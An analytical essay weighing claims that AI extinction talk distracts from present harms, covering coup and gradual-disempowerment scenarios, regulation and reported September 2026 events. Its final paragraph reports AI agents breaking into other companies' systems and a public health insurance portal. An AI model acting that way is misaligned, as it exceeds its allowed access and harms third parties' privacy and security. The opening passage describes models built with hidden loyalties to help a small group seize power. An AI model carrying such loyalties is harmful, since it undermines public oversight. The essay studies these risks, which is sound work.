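Some risk-focused researchers now treat concentration of power as a catastrophic risk in its own right. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research non-profit Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to take over a country. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. The August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

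AI that could replace soldiers and officials would remove that obstacle. A head of state might insist on military systems that obey one person. A company's leaders, or a single engineer, might secretly build loyalty to themselves into a model that the government later adopts. A small group might also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. AI executives are among those who might do this, so the scenario looks like an extreme version of Whittaker's warning about a handful of corporations.

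*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without anyone planning it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. Each time AI fills one of these roles more cheaply, an employer or ministry has a reason to switch, and people lose a little bargaining power. A state that collects most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to voters, much as many political scientists have argued about states that depend on oil revenue. Companies could then press for laws that favor automation, and AI-made media could help make those laws popular. By the time most people objected, they might have no way to make anyone listen, and the loss of control could be permanent.

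Neither scenario requires a conscious machine, and *Gradual Disempowerment* does not require a disobedient one either. Both are forecasts about systems more capable than today's, so they share the weakness Whittaker sees in the extinction story. They have better historical precedents than that story, though, because people have seized power many times.

### Where she would still disagree

Whittaker blames companies and the people who run them, while researchers who fear extinction more often blame competition. Explaining his fears at a 2023 conference, Hinton said the development of AI was "just inevitable in the capitalist system", or with countries competing, according to MIT Sloan. Project Maven supports both explanations. Google's workers forced the company to give up the contract, which shows that executives had a choice. But the Pentagon then gave the work to other companies, including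 Palantir, and the programme grew.

Whittaker and these researchers also disagree about who should make decisions about AI. The Forethought report recommends that AI companies and governments set rules against AI helping with coups, check models for hidden loyalties, and share powerful systems widely enough that no small group has them alone. Whittaker would see this as relying on the institutions she distrusts to police one another. She wants decisions to start with workers and the people AI already harms. Brauner and Chan are closer to her on this, since they object that people subject to automated welfare decisions had little say in them.

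Whittaker's main remedy is organised labour, because companies cannot run without their workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how that could stop being true, and Cotra's estimate suggests this may happen early inside AI companies. For now, the engineers who direct the models are hard to replace, so a walkout would still hurt the companies. If AI takes over most of their work, a protest like the one against Maven will have much less force. Whittaker therefore has a practical reason to care whether the forecasts are right.

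## Does extinction talk divert attention or serve the companies?

In her June 2023 newspaper interview, Whittaker called the extinction scenario a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that people were using to "hijack attention" from the problem regulation needs to solve. This was claim 4, that extinction talk draws attention away from corporate control and present harms, and it came close to claim 5, that extinction talk serves the companies. Either claim could be true whether or not AI threatens extinction. X and Sharma (2026) argued in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may also kill everyone.

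### What diversion requires

Extinction talk can divert attention from present harms only if attention is limited, if the two topics compete for the same share of it, and if the talk itself causes present harms to get less. Attention is limited, since a newspaper has one front page and a legislature passes few laws a year. It is less certain that the two topics compete. For example, editors who see that readers are worried about flying tend to run more stories about both faulty aircraft doors and overtired pilots, and cut something unrelated.

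Competition for attention is more plausible between people than between topics. A television programme that wants one AI expert can invite Hinton or Gebru, and viewers will hear more about discrimination if it invites Gebru. A minister who asks Altman about extinction will probably hear his views on copyright too. Whittaker's complaint that the press deferred to "the father" of AI was about which people get attention.

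Swoboda and colleagues examined four ways extinction talk might distract from present harms. It might attract investment to AI, let technology executives dominate policy while they argue for self-regulation, help companies steer debate towards the future, or lead politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet. For each, they asked whether it had happened, whether extinction talk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from those harms. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the funding and the alarm. Executives have dominated policy in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they did so by playing down dangers.

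They judged the distraction argument "largely unsupported" but allowed that some trade-offs are real. For example, a regulator worried about bias might make companies clean their training data, which may do little to prevent extinction. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The paper's reasoning about causes is sound, but much of its evidence is a handful of American policies from 2023 and 2024.

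### What readers think

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on individual readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance and balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

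Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risk from AI, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the tone would not differ between topics. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how significant they would be.

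The table gives the effect of the existential headlines, in points on each scale, compared with reading nothing.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
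| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, and in February they also made people slightly more worried about immediate harms. In June, all the groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. They rated the two as having about equal impact, which is strange if they took extinction literally.

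The fall of 0.42 in May is what we would expect if extinction talk distracted people, since a biased hiring program may seem a small matter next to the end of humanity. But Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, which raises the chance of a fluke. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (a p-value of 0.051 against 0.05). It did not reappear in the larger June sample.

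However, these ratings don't make participants choose between the two dangers, as an editor must when deciding which story leads. Five headlines read in one sitting are also a weak stand-in for years of news. In the University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post critical of the distraction argument, went further and said the claim "simply is not true". The experiments justify only Hoes's version. They are good evidence that extinction talk does not make individuals stop caring about present harms. But Whittaker was talking about what regulators try to solve, and a minister can drop a bill on hiring software even if voters are still worried about it.

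### What funders and governments did

Funders kept supporting work on AI's present harms after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. That August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, $1.33 million over three years. Ford's 2021 grant to the group had been $570,000 over five years. In November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work of this kind. Grants take months to arrange, so the foundations may have settled some of them before the warnings, but these commitments rule out a sudden collapse in funding.

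Whittaker's argument fits Britain better. Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper on the impacts of foundation models that governments had overemphasised catastrophic risk, leaving a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers had already documented. One of their examples was the British government's November 2023 AI Safety Summit. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The government explained that other international bodies were already working on present harms.

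Britain also founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and funded it well. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. This is the kind of agenda-setting Whittaker described, although nobody knows whether ministers would otherwise have spent the money on discrimination. The House of Lords, by contrast, called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

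Recent American policy suggests that extinction talk does not divert attention from present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. If the two causes were rivals, one should have gained when the other lost, but work on bias suffered its largest setback in Washington under a government that also dismissed concerns about extinction.

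The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers both present-day harms and risks from advanced AI. It bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and regulates others, such as hiring. Late in the negotiations, lawmakers added duties for developers of the most capable models and kept the other provisions.

### How a safety law could help the companies it restrains

Suppose a government requires a licence to train very capable models, and meeting its conditions costs $20 million a year. That would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that brings in $20 billion, but all of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $20 million. The licence would protect the large company from competition, and officials would probably need that company's engineers to help write the technical rules. Fear of extinction makes such a strict requirement look reasonable.

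Altman proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023, two weeks before the Center for AI Safety published the statement he signed, so Whittaker's suspicion was fair at the time. In June 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous.

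In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. Because the threshold spared small companies, the bill would have done little to keep them out of the market. Most of the large companies it covered, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed it. Anthropic criticised an early version but concluded, after legislators softened the bill, that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported it.

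Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, which addressed catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues note that he worried about the burden on California's AI companies and thought the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models. But he signed several bills addressing present harms from deepfakes and other false content.

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, already published such a policy, so the law required little new work from it while imposing the same duty on its competitors. This is the closest thing to regulatory capture in California's AI legislation, but it is a weak form because the law mostly makes the companies disclose more to the public.

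Political spending also fits the licensing story badly. Leading the Future, a political committee, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes candidates who favour strict AI laws, whom much of the industry calls "doomers". Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety bill. Investors who expected to profit from fear of extinction would be unlikely to fund campaigns against politicians who act on it. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026.

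### September 2026

The best test of the distraction argument came in autumn 2026. Early that September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%. Hinton told the BBC that the figure was not unreasonable, but that nobody knew how to make a sensible estimate.

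On 12 September Amodei published an essay saying that companies must improve their models more slowly. Musk and Altman publicly agreed within three hours, and Hassabis did by evening, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies, with offices, badges and company laptops. He also wanted democratic governments to help the companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic had immediately committed to the evaluators and that OpenAI had promised to follow. The evaluators were a concrete step that the 2023 statement had lacked, but the limits on speed still depended on others agreeing to them.

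Critics answered within two days. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) left the executives' sincerity aside and called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. On the same day, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) attacked the executives' standing as experts, arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable judges of it. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, an October essay for Prospect magazine, he added that the industry had spent years setting the terms of the debate.

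In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Goodman (2026) quotes Gebru as saying that technology leaders were marketing their products as "superintelligent" and lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that courts would not hold them liable under existing laws. In *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, Ringer (2026) similarly accuses the companies of trying to "launder responsibility" for tools they had made. Whittaker repeated her case to the BBC that October.

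Gebru's version of claim 5 fits the California record better than the licensing story does. A company that wants neither strict licences nor lawsuits would oppose SB 1047 and sign voluntary promises. On 29 September Trump and a group of executives, including Amodei, Musk and Brockman, signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Amodei had called for government regulation less than three weeks earlier. It is hard to tell how far the companies chose this outcome, because Trump was unlikely to sign a binding law. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that he had blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI.

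Coxon doesn't fit the critics' account well. He was neither an executive nor an investor raising money, and he was accusing his own employers. The press may well have listened to him because he was an insider, as Ball complained, but he used that status against the companies.

The alarm also exposed the companies to a threat of regulation in Washington. Berkowitz reported that members of Congress were begging the Speaker of the House to keep it in session and do something about AI, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. Swoboda and colleagues had predicted this, arguing that frightening people was risky for a company because frightened lawmakers regulate. Once that threat existed, a slowdown on the companies' own terms became the less damaging option for them. Berkowitz thought it might be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown.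 The executives may have believed their warnings and still have chosen the remedy that suited them. In Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026), Malo Bourgon, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute has warned of extinction for years, granted that there were reasons to be cynical about the executives but thought they were sincere.

### What the companies gained and lost

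David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

In an interview released earlier on the day Sacks wrote, Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do that work better as a private company. The delay was a sacrifice, since it put off a chance to raise a great deal of money, but a company can postpone a share sale without slowing the development of its models. OpenAI and Anthropic had also promised outside evaluators, which did not need a law either, but the evaluators would monitor development and not by themselves slow it.

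ABC News reported that Anthropic was racing towards a potentially record-breaking share sale, so Amodei was warning about the company's technology just as it needed to attract investors. Lennard asked whether such warnings were hype to draw in more investment. She also noted that AI stocks had fallen during the alarm, which suggests that the warnings did not work as hype, though a few days of trading are weak evidence either way.

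A joint slowdown could also benefit the companies because, if competitors agree to improve their products more slowly, each can spend less on competing without falling behind. Antitrust law restricts such agreements. Amodei wanted the US government to help the leading companies coordinate, while Altman said OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Whittaker would have good reason to oppose an exemption that let the largest companies set a common pace.

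### Did present harms drop off the agenda?

By Lennard's own account, opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines in September 2026, more than three years after the Statement on AI Risk. This suggests that extinction talk had not stopped people from noticing present harms or organising against them, though they might have done so sooner without it.

The two worries also combine to put pressure on the companies. Berkowitz said the calls for a slowdown came amid unpopular data centres, panic about doom scenarios, and lawmakers who saw votes in a crackdown before the midterm elections. It is harder to judge whether the new alarm then drew those lawmakers away from present harms, because nobody can know what they would have done that autumn if Coxon had kept his job.

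Some of the events behind the alarm were present harms. Democracy Now! reported that AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into other companies' systems in the months before, and that OpenAI's agents had got into the portal of Australia's public health insurance programme. An official investigating that break-in would be dealing with privacy, corporate negligence and loss of control in the same case.
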